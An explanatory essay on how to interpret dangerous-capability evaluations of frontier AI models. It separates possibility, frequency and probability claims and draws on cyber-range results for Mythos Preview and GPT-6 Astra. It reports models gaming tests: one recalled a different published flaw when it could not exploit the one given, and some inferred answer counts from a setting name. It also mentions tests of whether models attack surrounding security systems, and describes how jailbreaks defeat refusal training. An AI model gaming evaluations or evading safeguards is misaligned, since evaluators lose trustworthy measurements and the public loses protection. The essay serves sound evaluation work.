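# Possibility, frequency and probability claims in reports on dangerous AI capabilities

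## Three kinds of claim in reports on dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether, or how well, an AI model can do or assist something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or producing a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish the results. A typical finding takes the form "the model can do X", which is ambiguous. Some readers will take it to mean that the model did X at least once in a test, others that it does X fairly reliably, and others that someone is likely to cause harm with it. Evidence that settles whether one of these claims is true may not settle the other two.

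### Who runs the tests, and under what conditions

Developers do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most evaluations in-house and also brought in outside testers, whose input informed its risk assessment and launch decision. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as METR and Apollo also test models, but outsiders tend to work under tight limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testers who get restricted access, little technical information and only days to test when they might want weeks. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Testers under these limits may miss a capability or, without time to rerun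 a doubtful test, overstate one.

A test is made up of attempts, each of which is one independent run of a model on a task with a fixed budget of time, text or money. How well an attempt goes depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that define what a result is about, including the exact version of the model, whether it has had further specialised training, its settings, the tools it can use and the limit on how much text it may process.

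Results on dangerous tasks also depend heavily on whether the safeguards are on. Safeguards include training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a released product can hide how capable the underlying model is. Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted users get Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).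 Even a careful document can describe safeguards inconsistently. The company says in one passage of the system card that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" and in another that it has none.

What a model can do when directed to a task differs from what it tends to do unprompted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a separate test of that tendency, in which the company observed whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task.

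Whether a capability is dangerous also depends on its setting. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. He compares this path to a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs. For instance, a model may help design an experiment without supplying the materials, so a well-equipped laboratory is much closer to the same outcome than a novice. Evaluators use a threat model to describe who might cause harm, by what steps, and against what target. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI model and without it. Testers measure it by giving some people the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search.

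OpenAI writes a threat model for each hazard it tracks and uses these models to set its thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults the company for leaving their approval to an internal group. This matters because a well-run test can still examine the wrong actor or the wrong step.

### Model reports, thresholds and release decisions

A model report is the document in which a developer publishes test results for a model. Companies usually call it a system card or a model card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for such reports. It finds little consistency in the detail they give and notes that many omit basic facts about how the developer ran the tests. Developers may also revise a model report after publishing it. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and amended the model report on 22 and 29 September.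 The first amendment added results from updated versions of some tests. Anthropic also publishes a broader document every three to six months, such as its *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which covers its models together and assesses the overall danger they pose.

These results matter because developers have tied safeguards to them. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies of this kind, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). OpenAI uses two levels, "High" for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for capability that could open unprecedented ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model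 at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Some of this may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way.

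OpenAI concluded from automated benchmarks and expert-led tests that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

When a model crosses a threshold, people still have to decide what to do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. It rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry and cannot promise to follow alone. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling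 Officer make the final decision. They have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires more than a test score.

### The three claims

A possibility claim is a statement that a model has done, or could do, a task at least once under stated conditions. These conditions include the model version, the elicitation, the budget, the state of the safeguards and the target. Philosophers disagree about what "could" means when nobody has yet seen a success, but one genuine recorded success is enough to establish the claim.

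A frequency claim is a statement of how often a model succeeds at a task over repeated attempts under stated conditions. It gives a success rate, p, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds given the model, the task, the elicitation and the budget. All four are part of the claim. With better tools or a larger budget, p may change, so a model has no general success rate at "hacking".

A probability claim is a statement of how likely a harmful event is to occur in the world within a stated period, such as a year. That probability depends on who might attempt the harm, how many attempts they make, the safeguards on the model and the defences of the target. Much of this information is not about the model, so testing the model alone cannot provide it.

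Published sentences do not always distinguish the three kinds of claim. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra "can find previously unknown security flaws", given "the right tools and access". This is a possibility claim with loosely stated conditions. In its report on the release, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios (2026) changed "can" to "can potentially". But OpenAI had already announced that Astra found such flaws in the company's tests, so the possibility was no longer in doubt. "Potentially" might refer to how often the model succeeds or to whether anyone will use it that way, but readers cannot tell which.

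On one automated biology test, Anthropic concluded that the models could meet some of the criteria but were "not reliably successful" at the task, which combines a possibility claim with a rough frequency claim. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company defines one threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The safety goal it recommends at that threshold is for developers to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", which is a probability claim. A developer can therefore cross the threshold on evidence of what a model can do, but need evidence about the likelihood of harm to show that it has met the goal.

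### One result, read three ways

Suppose a developer builds a practice network of a few computers and asks a model to break in and retrieve a particular file. The safeguards are off, the model has a standard set of tools and a fixed budget, and no human defender is watching. The developer runs ten attempts, each on a fresh copy of the network, and the model retrieves the file in three.

The three successes support the possibility claim that this model, set up in this way, can complete this simulated intrusion. One success would have been enough, and the other two only add some protection against a scoring mistake. The claim applies only under the conditions tested, so it does not extend to a network with alert defenders or to the same model with its safeguards switched on.

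The frequency claim estimates p at 0.3, from three successes in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be much lower or higher, so a statistician would also report a confidence interval (a range of rates compatible with the result). The measured rate also depends on the setup. If the developer switched the safeguards on and the model refused every time, the rate would fall to zero although the model's underlying skill had not changed.

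The ten attempts leave the probability claim almost untouched. To see why, suppose that over a year people make N real attempts with the model's help, that each has the same chance q of causing serious harm, and that the attempts are independent of one another. The probability of at least one harmful event is then

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

The test measures neither N nor q. N depends on how many people want to do this, have access to the model and choose it over other means. The 0.3 can't be used for q, because a real attacker has to get past the model's safeguards, find a target that resembles the practice network in the ways that matter, escape the notice of defenders, and then turn access into damage. The formula also assumes that attacks are independent, which may not hold, because a first successful attack may lead defenders to repair the flaw that later ones would have used.

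So the developer cannot conclude that three in ten real attacks will succeed, or that any will. But an analyst who has separate evidence about attackers, safeguards and defences can use the estimate of 0.3 as one input to a risk model, after adjusting for the differences between the practice network and real ones.

### How the claims bear on one another

If the scoring was right, a success shows that p, the probability of success, is above zero under the conditions of the test, but not how far above. A model that succeeds almost every time and a model that succeeded once by luck both satisfy the possibility claim, and for many threat models the difference between them is crucial. Failures are weaker evidence about possibility than successes, because a run of failed attempts is compatible with a p that is small but above zero.

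A success rate alone does not determine the probability of misuse. If p is 0.3 but nobody with harmful intent ever gains access to the model, N is zero, and so is the probability of harm by this route. If a great many people try against weak defences, the probability approaches 1 with the same model and the same p. Even a very small q gives a high probability of at least one harmful event if N is large enough, so a low success rate in a test is not reassuring on its own.

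Conversely, a model may be able to do a dangerous task even if the probability of misuse is low. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached its threshold for helping with known chemical and biological weapons, while admitting that it is hard to be fully confident either way. It also judges the catastrophic risk in this category to be low, though "still not negligible", because of classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the weights. This judgement depends on those protections, so if someone found a reliable way around them, the probability would rise even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

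Real-world harm supports one inference about a model's capabilities. If people have caused harm by having a model carry out a task, its success rate at that task was above zero under their conditions, even if an earlier test suggested otherwise. This establishes possibility but not uplift, since the same people might have managed just as well without the model.

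## What it means to say that a model "can" do something

A possibility claim covers what a model has done and what it could do. Test records show what it has done, but whether a claim about what it could do is true depends on the meaning of "could", which has at least two senses. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) describes a small child who rarely even hits the dartboard but announces, "I can hit the bullseye on this throw". She is right if she means that it can happen, but her claim is not clearly true if she means that she is able to do it.

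In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin look for the sense of "can" that suits tests of AI models. They start from a crude test and correct its faults one at a time.

### The naive test and the need for reliability

To find out whether a model can do a task X, evaluators must choose problems that require X and decide what counts as success. They must also fix the conditions, which include the prompt, the method of choosing each next word, the tools and any filters. In the naive test, evaluators give the model one problem under one set of conditions and take success to mean that it can do X and failure to mean that it cannot.

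Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he correctly calls a single vase a forgery, he may have guessed. A more extreme example is UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with every token equally likely. UNIFORM might write anything that a language model might write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 100-token text is 1 in 10^500, which is still above zero. If any chance above zero were enough for ability, UNIFORM would be able to do anything that can be done by producing text. Harding and Sharadin hold that very few ability claims are true of it, and conclude that ability requires more or less reliable success across a range of suitable problems.

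A single failure is also a poor guide to what a model can do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some causes other than a lack of ability, such as ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misreads the answer.

Harding and Sharadin do not say how reliably a model must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines two thresholds on the probability of success. Success is practically impossible below a tiny value, ε, and reliable capability, as distinct from "lucky guesses", starts at a higher value, δ. But δ can be anything above zero and up to one, so evaluators still have to choose it.

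### Competence, performance and the orthodox analysis

Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying skill, from performance, what someone does on an occasion. Kevin, for example, might fail in a badly lit room and still be knowledgeable about vases. Models' performance also varies a great deal with the background conditions. They often do better with worked examples in the prompt, and a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat refusal training, can produce answers that the model otherwise withholds. Harding and Sharadin suggest that in such cases the performance changes while the competence stays the same.

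This leads to what they call the orthodox analysis, which holds that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. They think most machine-learning practitioners already work with this idea, and it fits safety testing well, since elicitation is largely a search for such conditions.

The name comes from an older view about people, which holds that "she can do X" means roughly that the relevant facts about her and her situation are compatible with her doing X. Mandelkern and colleagues object that this is too weak, because hitting a bullseye is compatible with everything true of the child. Harding and Sharadin's version avoids this objection by requiring reliability, which neither the child nor UNIFORM has.

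### Success by coincidence and the conditional analysis

Reliable success can still happen for the wrong reason. Kevin may have memorised every vase in the test, or he may be picking out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries. A model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin also give real cases. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as word overlap, and did worse on examples built so that those shortcuts would fail. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard set of cause-and-effect problems.

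So they add a condition. Once evaluators have fixed how to pose and score X, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the problems:

If the model's output is "best explained by its being directed at" doing X, then the model succeeds at X.

They use "trying" as shorthand for meeting the "if" part, without implying that the model has intentions. In these terms, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed were it to try.

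They also propose that a model counts as trying to do X if its output changes when the evaluator alters something that matters to X, and stays the same when the evaluator alters something that does not. A model that is really adding will change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and keep it when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model told to say 57 fails the first check. The evaluator discards the runs in which the model was not trying, looks at its success in the rest, and repeats the process under other background conditions.

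In a hacking test, this would mean moving or repairing the flaw in a program and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The paper acknowledges that the method has limits. It cannot separate two skills that always produce the same behaviour, and for some tasks every change to the input matters. If the evaluator discards most of the runs, the rest support only a weak claim.

### The charge of circularity

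Philosophers have long criticised definitions of ability in terms of trying. In a well-known example, Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed if he tried to take one, but he cannot bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say that he can take one. Mandelkern and colleagues respond that a person can do X if some "practically available" action would, if tried, result in X. Roughly, an action is available if the person could reasonably decide on it, and taking a red sweet may not be available to Larry.

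Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, replies that Larry may not know about his phobia. He could then reasonably decide to take a sweet and still be unable to try. Kittle also argues that the approach is circular. Trying to do something is already acting, so asking whether Larry can try repeats the original question. If the theory has no good account of being able to try, cases like Larry's refute it. If it has one, that account could serve as the definition of ability, and the "if" would be unnecessary. He adds that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction without trying to do anything. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, conclude from past failures that probably no conditional account will succeed.

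Larry's case has a parallel in AI. Suppose that, after training, no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin raise this case themselves and suggest borrowing the idea of available actions. They say an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it.

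This seems to be the best reply to Kittle. Evaluators can estimate a probability by running the model, without first deciding what it is able to do, and "trying" in this thin sense does not require a mind. Nor is the "if" superfluous. Leaving out accidental successes, the success rate p splits into two factors:

p = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

Suppose one model refuses in 99% of runs and succeeds in 80% of the rest, while another always tries and succeeds in 0.8% of runs. Both have a probability of success per run, p, of 0.008. A jailbreak that gets the first model to try in 90% of runs raises its p to 0.72, but the second has no refusals to overcome. A count of successes would not show this difference, which is important for safety. Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction when they argue that refusal training mostly makes models try less often, leaving their skill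 intact.

If a model never tries, the second factor is undefined, and the authors doubt that there is a definite answer. They suggest that a little extra training may help, because a model that needs only that much to show the behaviour probably had the ability already. This is not a general theory of ability. But Kearl and Wallace object to conditional accounts mainly as explanations of what ability ultimately is, and evaluators don't need such an explanation.

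### Generic ability, specific ability and the ability of a user

A person who can break a vase by dropping it cannot do so while it is in thick bubble wrap. Mandelkern and colleagues say that she keeps the generic ability, which is not tied to an occasion, but lacks the specific ability to break it now. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to safeguards. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, it would be true both that the model can produce such outputs, in the generic sense, and that the product containing the model and the filter cannot produce them in use.

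A model that has only memorised the answers lacks the generic ability, but Harding and Sharadin allow that it has the specific ability in a setting where nobody asks it anything new. This matters for hazards because a dangerous procedure recited from memory may be as useful to an attacker as one the model worked out.

Mandelkern and colleagues define generic ability as success in a suitable proportion of normal situations. Kittle doubts that there is always a normal situation to appeal to. He imagines Mary, who can memorise a pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who needs classical music. Which conditions count depends on what the speaker has in mind. Similarly, if a model finds software flaws only with one set of tools, the claim that it can find them is incomplete unless the report names those tools.

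Tense also affects what an ability claim means. Boylan and Schultheis's *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* says that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" implies, on one prominent reading, that he did lift it. "The model was able to escape" may therefore report a single event, whereas "the model can escape" suggests a standing ability.

What a model can do also differs from what a person can do with it. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that could not create it alone. A model may also produce a sound plan that its user lacks the skill to carry out. Testing the model alone will not show what people can do with it, so researchers run uplift trials with people. Carro and colleagues leave these trials out of their framework for capability evaluations because the trials measure the effect of AI assistance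 on people.

Users' abilities also depend on what they know. Mandelkern and colleagues describe Lizzie, who is on a falling plane with a hundred buttons in front of her, one of which turns on the autopilot. She can press any of them but doesn't know which one to press. She can turn on the autopilot given all the facts, but not given what she knows. Someone who has not found the prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is in much the same position. If another person publishes that prompt, many users quickly gain an ability although the model has not changed.

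### One sentence under several readings

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra "can find previously unknown security flaws", given "the right tools and access". The meaning of this statement depends heavily on how "can" is read. Suppose, for illustration, that with its safeguards off Astra finds a real flaw in 80 of 100 test programs, and that its answers change when testers repair the flaws. The public version refuses all such requests. Vetted experts get a version that does not refuse, but novices who try that version cannot tell its real findings from its false alarms.

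| Reading of "can" | True in this case? |
|---|---|
| It can happen that Astra finds a flaw | Yes |
| Astra has the generic ability | Yes |
| The public version has the ability in use | No |
| A vetted expert can find flaws using Astra | Yes |
| A novice can find flaws using Astra | No |

If Astra found a flaw in only one program in 100, the first reading would still be true, but the second would be false by any ordinary standard of reliability. If it reported the same kind of flaw in every program, and the test programs all happened to contain one, it would have the ability on the orthodox analysis but not on the conditional one. OpenAI's wording is closest to the orthodox analysis, since "the right tools and access" implies that suitable conditions exist, but it leaves out how reliable Astra is. The company's announcement that Astra had found such flaws in tests shows only that the first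 reading is true.

### Degrees of capability and theories behind scores

"Can" and "cannot" also hide differences of degree. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) distinguish claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present. They find no agreed definition of capability that would support such claims rigorously, and discuss three candidates. The first defines a capability by behaviour over a stated range of inputs, such as correct addition of whole numbers. The second defines it by a mechanism inside the model that could do the task, even if that mechanism is seldom active. The third treats capabilities as underlying factors, inferred from how the scores of many models vary together.

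The choice between defining a capability by behaviour and defining it by mechanism can reverse a safety finding. A model that refuses every hazardous request in a test shows no hazardous capability in its behaviour, but it may still have the underlying mechanism. Anwar and colleagues also point out that elicitation can add a capability as well as reveal one. If a model can add, and the prompt fully explains how to multiply by repeated addition, it is unclear whether the model could already multiply. The same doubt arises when testers give a model detailed expert instructions for a hazardous task.

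Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation should state its theory of capability, because a score is evidence of ability only on some assumption about how the two are related. Most AI evaluations, they say, tacitly use classical test theory, which treats a score as true ability plus random error and so takes a simple average. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, allows for the difficulty of each question. In its most common form, for a single kind of ability,

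P(correct answer to question i) = σ(a_i θ − b_i)

where θ is ability, b_i is the question's difficulty, a_i is how sharply the question separates strong from weak candidates, and σ converts the result into a probability.

The paper applied four such theories to seven open models on eight tasks. Averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike, but item response theory gave one model that was equally accurate on two tasks a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Two theories that break ability into separate skills gave markedly different scores for social reasoning, because only one could attribute wrong answers to missing world knowledge.

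Evaluators of hazardous tasks need to know whether success requires every skill or any one of several. If a task has ten essential steps and a model can do nine, it averages 90% across the steps but cannot complete the task on its own. A user who can supply the missing step may be able to complete it. Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, which skills the test involves, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories. They accept that some people want benchmarks only as quick engineering tools, but reply that these benchmarks also rest on assumptions, which cause problems when others reuse the scores to support larger claims.

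### Whether danger lowers the standard

Harding and Sharadin concede in a footnote that the required reliability depends on the capability, because for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation at all. This could mean that the standard for saying a model "can" do something is lower when the capability is dangerous. Or the standard might stay the same, but a lower success rate should cause worry.

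Some evidence supports a flexible standard. Mandelkern and colleagues observe that the basketball player Stephen Curry "can" make a difficult shot even if he misses about half the time. But the standard is lower here because the shot is difficult, whereas high stakes can raise it. When the crew of the falling plane ask who can turn on the autopilot, they need someone who will succeed, and Lizzie would mislead them by answering "I can". If stakes lowered the standard for feared outcomes and raised it for hoped-for ones, a model with a 5% success rate at both attacking and repairing a program might count as able to attack it but not to repair it.

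Even when an output would be dangerous, a bare possibility of producing it is not enough to say that a model "can" do so. UNIFORM has some chance of writing out a weapon design, but nobody has reason to fear it. Hate speech is a special case because the output is itself the harm, so every occurrence counts. Finding a software flaw is usually only one step towards harm, so how much a low success rate matters depends on whether the attacker can cheaply run the model again and recognise a success.

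It is therefore clearer to keep one standard for ability and lower the success rate that causes concern. However, if a policy defines a capability threshold only by what a model "can" do, a developer could describe a 5% success rate as a lack of capability and so avoid the safeguards attached to that threshold. The developer can remove this risk by writing the worrying success rate and the test conditions into the threshold.

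## What a single success shows

One genuine success is enough to establish a possibility claim, so the claim is only as strong as the evidence that the success was genuine. The claim applies only to the conditions in which the success happened. Published demonstrations vary widely in both the strength of their evidence and the conditions they cover.

### What makes a success sound evidence

Someone has to check that the outcome occurred. In many hacking tests, the target holds a secret string, called a flag, which a model should be able to read only by breaking in. But a model may get the flag through a shortcut or a flaw other than the one under test. On one public benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a run counts only if the model retrieves a freshly generated flag and a separate AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. On another, OpenAI found that the public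 grading program could not reliably trace a success to the intended flaw, and added an AI auditor to do so.

Some claims are much easier to verify than others. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic announced that its researchers had used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the attack on a weaker version of HAWK by running the code for a few hours. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed and is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert often still has to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

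A report also has to state the test conditions, especially whether the safeguards were on. When OpenAI tested whether Astra would write code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, it completed 92% of the tasks under Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives selected organisations wider access for defensive work, and 2.4% without that access. A success under Daybreak Blue is therefore good evidence about the version those organisations use, but very poor evidence about the public version.

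A model can also succeed because it has information about the answers, either from its training or from the test software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. The exploit worked, but it is evidence of recall more than of the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. In a biology test, some interim versions of OpenAI's models used the name of a setting to work out how many correct answers each question had, which was one of the reasons OpenAI retired the test.

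A report of a demonstration should also record any human help. OpenAI notes that in most AI-assisted research on security flaws, a human expert directs the model, suggests where to look and steers it away from dead ends. Early users of the strongest hacking models gave a similar account in Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Such a success shows what the expert and the model can do together. To support a claim about the model alone, the record should include the prompts, any hints, and who recognised that the attack had worked.

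The number of attempts matters even for a possibility claim, because scoring is fallible. Suppose that a scoring program wrongly records a success in a fraction f of failed attempts, independently each time. If a model fails in all n attempts, the chance of at least one false success is

P(false success) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of being wrongly scored as a success, the chance of at least one false success is about 10% in ten failed attempts and 87% in 200. A lone success among hundreds of runs therefore needs much closer checking than one among a handful. Once someone has confirmed the break-in directly, the claim that the model can break in no longer depends on the number of attempts, though readers still need that number to judge how often the model succeeds.

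Headline scores often omit this count. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, states that Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten long attack scenarios. Its average success rate was 59%. The nine-of-ten figure supports nine possibility claims, not a 90% chance of success.

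Reproducing a success can mean rerunning the finished exploit or rerunning the model from the start. Rerunning the exploit confirms that the outcome was real, and trying it on other versions of the software shows how widely it applies. For example, Astra found a flaw in a widely deployed database system, and Irregular reproduced it on several release lines, including the latest. Rerunning the model tests whether it can reach the result again. If it can't, the first success is still real, but it looks more like luck.

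### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that each test a specific skill. A real intrusion requires many such skills in sequence, so AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks.

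The range, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

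The seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps, since the three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. So the model usually got more than halfway before it stopped. The three complete runs are the evidence that the model could take over the network. An average of 22 steps could not have shown this by itself, because a model that always got stuck at step 23 would have the same average.

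Records of partial progress make failures easier to interpret. A talk on *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* describes how testers divide long tasks into checkpoints and read the logs to find where a model gets stuck. Mythos Preview failed on a range called "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking operational technology.

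The model had several advantages on "The Last Ones". AISI told it to attack and gave it network access. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. Given these conditions, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of" autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone has gained access to the network. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

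This is a good example of a possibility claim. "At least" marks the result as a minimum, and the rest of the sentence states the main test conditions. The claim generalises from one simulated network to a class of real ones, but that class is narrow and the simulated network was built to resemble it. Later in the same post, AISI writes more loosely that the model "can exploit systems with weak security posture", which omits the size of the network and the need for prior access.

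AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could be partly chance. The earlier failures on "Cooling Tower" had left open whether the model could complete it, and the new successes show that it can. Anyone who had taken those failures as proof that "Mythos Preview cannot do this" would have been wrong about the newer checkpoint, which has the same name.

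By December there were also results on better-defended networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range was not trivially easy.

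AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other caveats from AISI's report. The range had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond to an attack. One standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake gave the models a more direct path to protected parts of the network than AISI had intended. The results therefore show that both Astra models can take over the network AISI built, but leave some doubt about whether they could do so if it were configured as AISI intended. Even so, the strongest models can now do far more than the minimum AISI established in April, which concerned small, weakly defended systems.

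### An outside check on a striking demonstration

A genuine demonstration can still give a false impression of how much has changed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared this claim with the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

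Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit-development benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models roughly equal, and Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to there being two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, while organisations in Anthropic's programme received a much stronger version. Epoch AI says the stronger version completed "Cooling Tower", which suggests that AISI's first results understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic released.

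The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. These increases fit Anthropic's claim, but they may also reflect the programme's offer of up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This does not show that small models could have done the same work, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

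Epoch AI also considered curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems any better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes the case as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but curl had been searched so thoroughly that it may have had few flaws left for any model to find, and it is only one program.

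None of this casts doubt on the flaws that Mythos Preview found. They are enough to show that the model can find such flaws, but showing that it can do something its predecessors could not requires a comparison under the same budget. Epoch AI had such comparisons for exploit development but not for finding flaws. It still concluded that the model's capabilities were more than hype, partly because fewer false alarms save human reviewers a lot of time.

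### The Astra decision

Astra raises a harder problem, because OpenAI used a few demonstrations to support a broad claim. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI made the stronger claim that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

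A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to produce, without human intervention, "functional zero-day exploits" that are "of all severity levels" and work against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw still unknown to the software's makers, and a hardened system has extra protections. The second is to devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

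One of the three main pieces of evidence OpenAI published in September came from a new version of ExploitBench, built because of suspected leaks in the old one. It used 20 serious flaws in a single browser component that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's 100% on the older version was measured differently, so the gap does not show how much Astra had relied on memory. Most of the new test concerned known flaws, but Astra also discovered and used two unknown ones.

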